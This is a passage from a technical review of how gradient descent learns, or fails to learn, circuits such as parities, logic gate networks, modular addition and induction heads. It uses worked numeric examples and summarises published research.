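Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove a general version for any collection of orthogonal functions.

For n = 30, 2ⁿ is 1,073,741,824, so the squared signal is about a billionth of G², and the signal itself is typically 1/32,768 of G. That would be enough if you could compute the gradient exactly, but training estimates it from examples. With m random examples, the squared sampling noise is roughly G²/m, so you would need about a billion examples per step, as many as there are different inputs, for the signal to match the noise.

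The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't avoid it. But it is an average over targets, and the difficulty comes from not knowing which bits determine the parity. A designer who knows the subset can build a network that is already close to the answer, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of the *whole* input.

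They also tested random parities on a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU neurons, although 1.5n are enough to represent any of them. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. By their analysis, training failed because the gradient contained too little information about the target, not because of local minima. Parity is therefore a function that the network can represent but that ordinary gradient descent cannot, in practice, learn.

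### Parities of only a few bits

If the target depends on only k of the n bits, there are far fewer candidates. With n = 50 and k = 3, for example, there are 19,600 subsets instead of 2⁵⁰. But any method that relies on noisy averages over the examples, as gradient descent usually does, still needs a number of steps that grows roughly as nᵏ.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary training comes close to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of network, including some with a single neuron, on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, batch size, starting distribution and error function, there was a learning rate at which at least a fifth of runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In most networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly.

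This example shows how gradient descent can find which bits matter. A single ReLU neuron receives five input bits, each +1 or −1, and its weights all start at 1, so it is on when at least three bits are +1. The target is x1x2, and the error is minus the target times the output, a simple choice that rewards agreement. The gradient for weight i is then minus the average of x1x2 × xᵢ, counting inputs for which the neuron is off as zero.

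- For x1, the product x1x2 × x1 is just x2. A single bit is often +1 when the majority is, and the average is 0.1875.
- For x3, the product is x1x2x3, which is less closely related to the majority. The average is −0.0625.

After one step with a learning rate of 1, the weights of x1 and x2 rise to 1.1875 and the other three fall to 0.9375. One neuron can't compute this parity, but its weights now show which bits the parity depends on, and a larger network can use that information.

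Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of average a *Fourier gap*. For this neuron, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). They proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn a k-bit parity this way if its starting weights are random signs and each batch has about nᵏ examples. The proof doesn't cover small batches, although these also worked in their experiments, even with one example per batch.

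### Progress while accuracy stays flat

An idealised network shows why the accuracy curve is misleading. The input is 300 bits, divided into three groups of 100, and the target is the product of one unknown bit from each group. The network computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. All the weights start at 1.

With the same error as before, averaged over all inputs, the gradient is zero for the 297 irrelevant weights, so they stay at 1. Each of the three relevant weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. By symmetry, all three have the same value w, so w grows at a rate of w². Its value at time t is 1/(1 − t), which rises slowly at first and then grows without bound as t approaches 1.

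A group's sum is w times the relevant bit plus 99 irrelevant bits, which typically add up to about ±10. The relevant bit has little effect on the sign of the sum until w is about 10.

| Time | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled but the accuracy has barely changed. Barak and colleagues prove that, when the groups are large, this kind of network has an error of at least 49% for almost all of its training time on parities of three or more bits.

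In ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This number rose gradually while the loss stayed flat, and it could distinguish real training from training on random labels. (Researchers have since found similar measures for networks that learn modular addition.)

Several of the experiments contradict the idea that training searches at random while the loss is flat. Guessing subsets at random would have the same chance of success on every guess, so some runs should finish almost at once. With 19,600 subsets, about 5% of runs would succeed within the first 1,000 guesses. But in a million training runs, none finished far ahead of the typical time.

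How long training took also depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. Making the network wider soon stopped speeding up training, whereas running a thousand guessers in parallel would find the answer about a thousand times sooner. These results are consistent with training amplifying a signal step by step.

The experiments also complicate Furman's guess that training builds a program one part at a time. Barak and colleagues found a parity task on which training a deep network one layer at a time did no better than chance, while training all the layers together reached nearly perfect accuracy. No single layer improved the answer by itself, so the parts had to develop together on this task.

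### Rewarding the intermediate steps

Gradient descent can learn much harder functions if the training signal also rewards partial answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this by giving a network k small images, each containing one straight line. The network had to output whether the number of downward-sloping lines was odd or even. One part of the network scored each image separately, and a second part combined the scores.

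A network can easily learn either part of the task, telling the slope of a line or computing the parity of three known bits. But when the researchers trained the whole network on the final answer alone, it learned the task for one or two images and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they trained it on the slope of each line as well, it did well within 2,500 steps for every number of images they tried, up to four.

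Each slope affects the final parity only in combination with the others. While the network's estimates of the other slopes are poor, improving its estimate of one hardly improves the answer. At the starting weights, the useful part of the gradient was already tiny compared with the noise for k = 3.

Some functions contain lower-degree terms that help gradient descent learn the higher-degree ones. The *staircase* x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 has such terms, while the parity x1x2x3 has none. Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with weights near zero and a small positive bias, so it is on for every input. The staircase correlates with x1 but not with x2 or x3 alone, so at first only the weight of x1 has a useful gradient. Once that weight is large enough, the neuron is on only when x1 is +1. On those inputs the staircase equals 1 + x2 + x2x3, which correlates with x2. Neurons that depend on both x1 and x2 can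 then come to depend on x3 in a similar way.

A function has the merged-staircase property if you can order its terms so that each introduces at most one new variable. The function x1 + x1x2x3 lacks the property because its second term introduces two new variables. In *The merged-staircase property* (2022), Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed that, for two-layer networks in a particular mathematical limit, the property is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning a function from a number of examples proportional to the number of input variables.

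A curriculum, which changes the mix of examples during training, can help in a similar way. Suppose each bit is +1 in 90% of the early examples instead of 50%. The covariance between a ten-bit parity and each of its bits is then 0.8⁹ × 0.36, or about 0.048, compared with zero for balanced inputs. Gradient descent can therefore detect each relevant bit separately, and training can move to balanced inputs once the network depends on those bits. Abbe, Elisabetta Cornacchia and Aryo Lotfi proved in 2023 that, for some mixtures of sparse and balanced inputs, presenting the sparse ones first lets a two-layer network learn parities that noisy gradient descent can't learn in the same number of steps from unordered examples. Zarechnev's carry-heavy examples similarly made a rare but informative pattern common.

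The same idea applies to tasks with several steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studied chains of k permutations, some given in the input and some hidden. Methods that rely on noisy averages need a number of examples exponential in k if they train only on full-length chains. With shorter chains in the training data, gradient descent on a transformer needs only polynomially many. It also works when short and long chains are mixed from the start instead of presented in order of length.

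A third option is to make the network write out intermediate answers and train it on each one. For the parity of all 30 bits, these could be x1x2, then x1x2x3, and so on. Each answer is the product of two input bits or earlier answers, so there are at most 1,653 pairs to choose from at each step, compared with about a billion subsets of the bits. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025) that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if it receives the correct intermediate parities.

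In all these parity examples, though, the helper supplies much of the solution. Correct intermediate parities reveal which bits are in the subset, and the slope labels specify what the first part of the network should compute. Ordinary text contains many worked solutions and easy problems, so it may give similar help without anyone planning it, but these theorems don't measure how much it gives.

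### Networks that imitate any learning algorithm

Gradient descent can learn large parities if you can choose the network and its starting weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that stochastic gradient descent can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, to almost the same accuracy. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned.

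Abbe and Sandon build a computer inside the network and use gradient descent to write to its memory. An efficient learning algorithm repeatedly reads an example and updates its memory, and a polynomial-size circuit can compute each update. They convert that circuit into neurons and store each bit of memory as the sign of a weight.

Training would normally disturb the circuit, so the construction uses an activation function with flat regions and keeps the circuit's neurons inside them, where the derivatives are zero and the weights therefore never change. Control neurons hold each memory weight fixed in the same way, except when the algorithm requires it to change.

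A simplified memory cell shows how a gradient step can write a bit. Suppose the output equals the memory weight, which is 1, the target is −1, and the error is half the squared difference. The derivative is 2, so a step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weight to −1 and flips the bit. If the target were 1, the derivative would be zero and the bit would not change. The network can therefore write only after a wrong answer, and the construction has to allow for this.

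Such a network can learn parities by collecting examples and solving the equations. This doesn't contradict the earlier bound, which concerns the *average* gradient over all inputs. The gradient from one example can carry the details of that example, but averaging over many examples blurs them together. For gradient descent with noise added to each step, Abbe and Sandon prove that accuracy is at most

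½ + (J/σ) × (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the number of examples in each batch, σ is the size of the noise, and J measures how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were random. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. When m and n are both large, the last factor is close to zero and the network can do little better than guess. When m is 1, the factor is at least 1 and the bound usually rules out nothing. So whether a network can learn parity depends on the batch size and the starting weights as well as the architecture.

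Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, takes a different route to a similar result. He starts with an ordinary network and any algorithm that can compute good weights for it, written as a Turing machine. He then adds a second network whose training imitates that machine:

1. The first training step copies the labels into some of the weights and switches the output to the added network.
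2. Each state of the machine corresponds to a corner of a geometric shape. The error slopes from each corner towards the one for the machine's next state, so each training step carries out one step of the program.
3. When the program halts, a last step switches the output back to the original network, which now uses the weights that the program calculated.

No gradient passes through the original network. Welper also needs some operations that block gradients and an update rule that jumps from corner to corner instead of taking small steps. In one version, the added layers are large enough to encode every possible state of the machine, including all possible contents of its tapes. A second version is much smaller, but its error no longer falls steadily. He presents the result as a statement about what is possible, not as a practical method.

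Neither construction explains why ordinary training works. In both, a person found the learning algorithm and built it into the network, and gradient descent only runs it. An ordinary network starts with random weights, and nothing in it protects a circuit from updates or reserves weights for memory. Abbe and Sandon also show that parity learning fails if you add enough random noise to the starting weights and to each step, provided the derivatives stay moderate and the learning rate is small.

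The constructions do show that a general claim such as "gradient descent can't learn parity" needs conditions. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training from random starting weights fails, even without added noise, if the average squared correlation between the target and a randomly weighted network shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the input grows. If they are right, theorists could predict some failures without training the network.

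## How does gradient descent compare with other methods of searching for a circuit?

Constraint solvers and evolutionary search can also find circuits, and unlike gradient descent, neither needs derivatives. A constraint solver takes the conditions that a correct circuit must meet and looks for an assignment of values that satisfies them all. Evolutionary search mutates a population of circuits and keeps the best. A fair comparison requires giving the methods the same task, which researchers seldom do.

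### Four methods on the same circuits

Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016), in *TERPRET*, made such a comparison. They designed a language for describing programs with blanks in them, along with software that translates each description for four search methods:

- **Gradient descent.** Each blank holds a probability for every possible entry. The program runs on these probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct outputs.
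- **Integer linear programming (ILP).** The blanks become variables that must equal 0 or 1 and obey a list of linear constraints.
- **An SMT solver** (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for entries that satisfy a logical formula.
- **Sketch**, a program synthesis system. It proposes entries that fit the examples so far, looks for an input on which they fail, and adds that input to the examples.

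In three of the twelve tasks, the methods had to find both the gates and the wiring of a Boolean circuit. One example is a full adder, which adds two bits and a carry and needs five gates.

| Circuit | Possible programs | Gradient descent | ILP | SMT | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit controlled shift register | about 10¹⁰ | no success | 2.5 s | 0.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Full adder | about 10¹³ | no success | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
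| 2-bit adder | about 10²² | no success | 3.6 hours | 174 s | 355 s |

On the first two circuits, gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs (120 training settings with 20 random starts each). With five times as many steps, it found the shift register once and the full adder three times. It did better on some other tasks, but only Sketch solved all twelve. With the best settings, every gradient descent run found a Turing machine that inverts a string of bits, but only 51% of runs did so across all the settings tried.

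### A ring of bits

Gaunt and colleagues then built a simpler task to find out why gradient descent failed. In this task, K bits form a ring. The first bit is 0, and each pair of neighbours must have even parity, meaning they are equal, so the answer is obviously all zeros.

Let μ be the current probability that a bit is 1. Suppose one of its neighbours has settled at 0 and the other at 1. The bit matches the first with probability 1 − μ and the second with probability μ. The product of the two is largest at μ = ½, so training leaves the bit undecided. An undecided bit also matches any neighbour exactly half the time, whatever the neighbour's value, so it gives the neighbour no reason to change. A ring of eight bits can therefore get stuck at

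0, 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0.

There are at least 2^((K−1)/2) such traps. From random starts, plain gradient descent solved the ring in every run with 4 bits, in 53% of runs with 8, in 14% with 16 and in none with 32. The best of 100 tuned settings worked in 70% of runs with 32 bits, but no setting worked with 128.

This failure differs from the one on the parity problem in the previous section, where the gradient carries almost no information about the target. Here each condition involves only two bits, and you can solve the ring by starting at the known bit and working around. Gradient descent gets stuck because the relaxation, which replaces each yes-or-no choice with a probability, creates stable intermediate values that don't correspond to any circuit.

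### Spare gates

Extra parts made these traps easier to avoid. Gaunt and colleagues used gradient descent to build a NAND gate (an AND followed by a NOT) out of other parts. The search succeeded from 36% of random starts with two gates and two wires, the minimum, and from 60% with three of each, even though the number of adjustable quantities rose from 14 to 30. The full adder was also easier to find with more gates and wires than it needs, and the redundant gates could be deleted afterwards.

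Spare hidden units had helped Mozer and Smolensky's networks in the same way. Constraint solvers generally slow down as a problem grows, so spare parts tend to hurt them. Gradient descent therefore has an advantage when you don't know in advance how large a circuit the task needs.

### Program search in 2026

The 2016 comparison used tiny tasks with exact answers, at most 16 examples and no errors in the data. It also used programming languages that people had designed for people to use. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) instead had neural networks learn the language during training. One network takes some input-output examples and predicts a sequence of instructions from a learned vocabulary, and a second network executes them one at a time. On a new task, gradient descent starts from several variations of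 the predicted sequence and adjusts the instructions, without changing either network's weights, until the program fits the examples.

In one test by Macfarlane and colleagues, the training tasks shifted a sequence by one to five places and the test tasks by six to ten. Their method's first guess was never right, and sampling more guesses raised accuracy only to 10%. They report strong accuracy with gradient search added, while none of the other neural methods they tried got more than 3%.

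This doesn't overturn the 2016 result, because they compared their system with neural and partly neural methods, not with constraint solvers. They also leave the final instructions as mixtures, since choosing a single instruction at each step might change what the program does. Gaunt and colleagues had the harder goal of finding source code that a person could read.

Gradient descent now also contributes indirectly, by training language models that write ordinary source code, which other software can run and test.

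### Logic gates with a gradient

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, used almost the same relaxation on much larger circuits, and it worked. Their method has five steps:

1. Wire the network at random. Each node reads two outputs from the previous layer, and the wiring never changes.
2. Give each node 16 adjustable numbers, one for each possible two-input gate. (Two bits have four combinations, and a gate can output 0 or 1 on each, so there are 2⁴ gates.) A softmax turns the numbers into probabilities.
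3. Replace each gate with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1. If a and b are the probabilities that two independent inputs are 1, then AND is ab, OR is a + b − ab, and XOR is a + b − 2ab.
4. Make the node's output the average of all 16 formulas, weighted by the probabilities. Every part now has a derivative, so gradient descent can train the network.
5. After training, keep the likeliest gate at each node and discard the other 15.

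Consider a single node learning XOR. If its 16 numbers all start at 0, each gate has probability 1/16. Half of the gates output 1 on any given input, so the node outputs 0.5 on all four. Take half the squared difference from the target, averaged over the four inputs, as the error. The derivative for each gate's number then depends on how many rows of its truth table match XOR's:

- XOR itself matches all four rows, and its derivative is −1/64.
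- Four gates, including OR and NAND, match three rows. Their derivatives are −1/128.
- Six gates match two rows, and their derivatives are 0.
- Four gates, including AND, match one row. Their derivatives are 1/128.
- The opposite of XOR matches none, and its derivative is 1/64.

With a learning rate of 64, chosen to keep the example short, training goes as follows:

| Steps | Probability of XOR | Output on 01 and 10 | Output on 00 and 11 |
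|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Gates that are nearly right gain probability at first and lose it later. Keeping only the most probable gate after step 3 gives an exact XOR. The search is easy because XOR is one of the available gates and the node already receives the right two bits. A large parity spread over many nodes would still have the gradient problem described in the previous section.

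Petersen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each digit has many output nodes, and the network chooses the digit with the most nodes outputting 1. A network of 384,000 gates got 98.47% right and took 7 microseconds per image on one processor thread. A conventional network with 22.6 million parameters got 98.40% and took 2.2 milliseconds, about 300 times as long. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, 5.12 million gates reached 62.1%, compared with 74.3% for the best fully connected network they cite. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) adapted the method to convolution, which applies the same small circuit all over an image, and raised the method's best CIFAR-10 result to about 86% with 61 million gates.

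Nearly the same relaxation may have failed on a five-gate adder because Gaunt and colleagues made gradient descent find the wiring as well as the gates. It may also have mattered that their circuits had no spare parts and had to be exactly right, whereas a digit classifier has thousands of redundant gates and can get 1.5% of images wrong. Some later logic networks do learn their wiring. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes one from 2024 that trains its connections and input thresholds along with its gates. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) keeps the wiring fixed but gives every gate direct access to the original input, to make deep networks easier to train.

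### What is lost when mixtures become gates

Gradient descent trains a network whose nodes are mixtures of gates, but each node in the final circuit is a single gate. When Petersen and colleagues replaced the mixtures with single gates, accuracy on MNIST fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found a drop of about 3% on CIFAR-10, which grew with depth. In their 12-layer network, almost half of the nodes, mostly in the early layers, were still about as far from being a single gate as untrained nodes.

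A node's most likely gate may not be the one whose outputs are closest to the node's. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a node with probability 0.4 on "output a", 0.3 on "output b" and 0.3 on OR. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which is closest to OR. Keeping only the most likely gate turns the node into "output a", which outputs 0 on 01, where OR outputs 1.

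Yousefi and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss by training with single gates from the start. On every forward pass, they added random noise to each node's 16 numbers and used only the gate with the highest total. The backward pass still computed the gradient of a mixture, because the choice of a single gate has no gradient. This method cut the accuracy loss by 98%, left no undecided nodes, and reached the ordinary method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. But they stopped most runs after 48 hours of computing, when the ordinary network was still improving.

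Choosing single gates early can also lower accuracy. In *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), a similar method that committed to one option on each pass got stuck at 88.5% accuracy on small Boolean tasks, while one that gradually sharpened its mixtures reached 100%.

Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proves that confident nodes don't guarantee a good circuit, even if training has found the best possible mixtures. For example, suppose the labels are coin flips, so the best prediction is 0.5, and the network averages the outputs of two chains. Each chain starts at 1 and has 69 nodes, and each node has probability 0.99 of passing its input on and 0.01 of outputting 0. Since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5, the mixtures give almost the best possible prediction. But the final circuit keeps only the most likely gate at each node, which passes the input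 on, so it always predicts 1. A circuit in which one chain outputs 1 and the other outputs 0 would be better, because it would predict 0.5.

Gerlach therefore uses the gradient to estimate how much the error would change if a node switched to a single gate. The estimate is the change in the node's output times the derivative of the error with respect to that output, much like Mozer and Smolensky's relevance for hidden units. It predicted the effect of switching to the most likely gate well. But when Gerlach used it to choose among all the gates, the choice often increased the error, because a linear estimate is unreliable for large changes. His training method therefore uses the estimate only to decide when to fix the most likely gate in place.

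### Evolving networks

Evolutionary search can make changes that have no derivative, such as adding a neuron, deleting a connection or swapping one activation function for another. But it becomes less effective as the number of weights grows. In a space with a million dimensions, only about a thousandth of a random step typically lies along the gradient, and half of all small random steps increase the error. Vegesna and Dahal (2025), in *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training*, consider direct search over the weights of a modern network intractable for this reason. They instead evolved the activity of a few layers on each training image, then used gradient descent to find weights that reproduce it. The resulting networks performed almost as well as ordinarily trained ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but needed three times as many convolutional layers as the network used in the search.

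For small networks, evolution can find circuits that are exactly right. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Nur Lan and colleagues evolved networks to minimise the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using it. One task was to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network can do this with a counter that goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, predicting the end of the string when the counter returns to 0. The evolved networks were small enough to read, and Lan and colleagues proved that several of them work on strings of any length. Recurrent networks trained by gradient descent usually drift on long strings, as happened with the networks that Giles and colleagues studied.

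Evolution doesn't deserve all the credit, because Lan and colleagues changed the objective as well as the search method. Their objective penalized description length, which ordinary training doesn't do. They needed evolution partly because the number of bits in a network changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

### Same picture, different circuit

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared evolved and trained networks that have the same output. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set and received mutated versions of them. Each picture is the output of a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks of the same architecture to reproduce several of these pictures, including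 a skull.

The two networks produced almost identical images but worked very differently. Each hidden neuron has a value at every pixel, so you can draw it as a picture. In the evolved skull network, these pictures showed meaningful parts and symmetries, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, they looked like patchwork, and changing a weight usually distorted the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*, and they suspect that large models have it too.

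The result is good evidence that matching outputs don't imply matching circuits. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, for several reasons.

First, the trained network had to copy a finished skull, whereas Picbreeder's visitors made one without setting out to. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley showed that Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm mostly failed to recreate the site's pictures when given them as targets. So the lack of a target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradients. Kumar and colleagues also emphasise the path the search took.

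Selection is another problem with the comparison, because visitors chose among mutated pictures, and this favored lineages in which a small change produced an interesting new picture. Changing one weight at a time tests for almost exactly that property. The comparison also covers only a few pictures, all of which people had liked enough to keep.

Finally, the network was trained on the pixels of only one picture. Nothing in that training required it to represent a mouth as a separate thing, because there was no other skull with its mouth open. A model trained on millions of images has to handle that kind of variation, so its internal structure could be better. Kumar and colleagues' suspicion about large models therefore needs to be tested on large models.

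### Where each kind of search wins

Constraint solvers do better than gradient descent when the circuit is small and must be exactly right. They can rule out many circuits at once by deduction, and they don't get stuck between two half-correct answers. But the computation they need rises steeply as the circuit grows. In the 2016 tests, going from the full adder to the 2-bit adder made the SMT solver about 90 times slower. The 2-bit adder has 10²² possible programs, while Yousefi and colleagues calculate that the MNIST logic network has about 10^462,382 possible gate assignments. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a direct encoding of the problem for a solver would need a separate variable for each gate's output on each image, or about 23 billion variables.

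Gradient descent scales to such problems because it needs only one forward and one backward pass to compute how to adjust every gate. It also handles noisy data better, because a single wrong label shifts an average gradient only slightly but can leave a constraint solver with no circuit that satisfies every example. Solvers can minimise the number of mistakes instead, as Gaunt and colleagues point out, but that makes an already large problem harder.

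Evolution is most useful when the network is small and either its design has to change or the goal has no gradient. None of these methods is best at everything. Gradient descent looks worst on tasks such as finding exact five-gate circuits, which are very unlike the tasks that made it popular.

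## What happens inside a network while a circuit forms?

A network's error does not reliably show whether a circuit is forming. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, accuracy stayed near 50% while the weights needed to solve the task were already growing. To watch a circuit form, you need to know what the finished circuit looks like. Researchers know this in detail for very few tasks, and the one they have studied most is modular addition. In this task, you add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2.

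### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables for operations such as modular addition and division. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training, a network got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. They called this late improvement *grokking*.

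The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. One task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Near the smallest training set from which the network generalised, removing another percentage point of the table increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At 45% per point, removing five points makes that time more than six times as long. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. A few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never generalised in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

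A late jump in accuracy, known as grokking, can suggest where to look for a forming circuit, but it doesn't prove that one is forming. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in linear regression too, which has no hidden units to organise. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the weights.

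### Addition on circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. It uses trigonometry:

1. Place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, and store the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle.
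2. Add the angles A and B of the two inputs, using cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. Give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is largest when c is the right answer, because the cosine of 0 is 1.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies.

For p = 7 and k = 1, the number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. For the sum 5 + 4, the first identity gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 after rounding. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the angle for 2.

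The scores for each answer, with a second frequency added, are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38. With two, it leads by 1.60, because both frequencies give the right answer the highest score but have different runners-up. For p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

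### Removing frequencies

The first clue was that the weights and activities repeated at regular intervals as the inputs increased. That alone wouldn't show that the network's answers depend on the pattern, so Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss. (The loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 4.73 for a uniform guess among 113 answers.)

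- They replaced 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy stayed the same.
- Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores increased the loss a lot. Removing everything except the five *reduced* it by 70%.
- Ten directions in the neurons' activity, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, feed the output scores. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.

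The improvements are less impressive than they sound, because the loss was already only 0.00000024. The important result is that the network fails without the parts the account includes but works without the rest.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues then repeated two of these ablations on checkpoints from earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, so it falls as the trigonometric circuit becomes usable. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data with the key frequencies removed, which measures how well the network would do by memorisation alone.

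| Epochs (passes through the data) | Phase | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During circuit formation, the loss on the training data stays close to zero, but the network's correct answers depend increasingly on the key frequencies, which is why excluded loss rises. The sudden improvement on unseen sums comes only in the cleanup phase, when the circuit is already largely built.

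A network can contain a working circuit and still fail the test. Suppose the circuit adds 5 to the right answer's score, while remnants of memorisation add random amounts of around 10 to every answer's score on unseen sums. The network will get most of those sums wrong until the remnants shrink.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to drive both later phases. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation. But weight decay can't be essential in every case, because Power and colleagues' million-step division run grokked without it.

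You can't compute restricted loss until you know which frequencies the finished network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual procedure as analysing the finished network and then applying the measure to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

### Induction heads

Language models don't come with a known formula to look for, but one circuit in them is simple enough to follow. Suppose a text contains the tokens "Kel", "vin", "said", "hello", "to", "Kel". A good guess for the next token is "vin", even if the name never appeared in the training data. Two attention heads in different layers can make this prediction:

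1. At every position, a *previous-token head* copies in information about the token before. The position of "vin" now also carries the information "comes after Kel".
2. At the second "Kel", an *induction head* compares the current token with this copied information. It finds a match at "vin", attends to that position and raises the score of "vin" as the next token.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers at many points in training. They measured *in-context learning*, or how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5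 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve.

The models' mistakes changed as the mechanism predicts. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, "Mrs Potter" first appears after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". The models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during the window, because they now predicted "Dursley" again after "Mrs".

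### Which evidence is causal?

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. The evidence is strong for small models but much weaker for large ones.

| Evidence | Models | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | All sizes with two or more layers | Correlational |
| An architecture that makes induction easier brings in-context learning forward | Mostly informative for small models | Intervention on the architecture |
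| Removing induction heads removes in-context learning | Small models only | Causal |

An ordinary one-layer model can't form an induction head, because no earlier layer can copy in the previous token. Olsson and colleagues tested a modified architecture in which each head's keys mix in the key from the previous position, so an induction head no longer needs a head in an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

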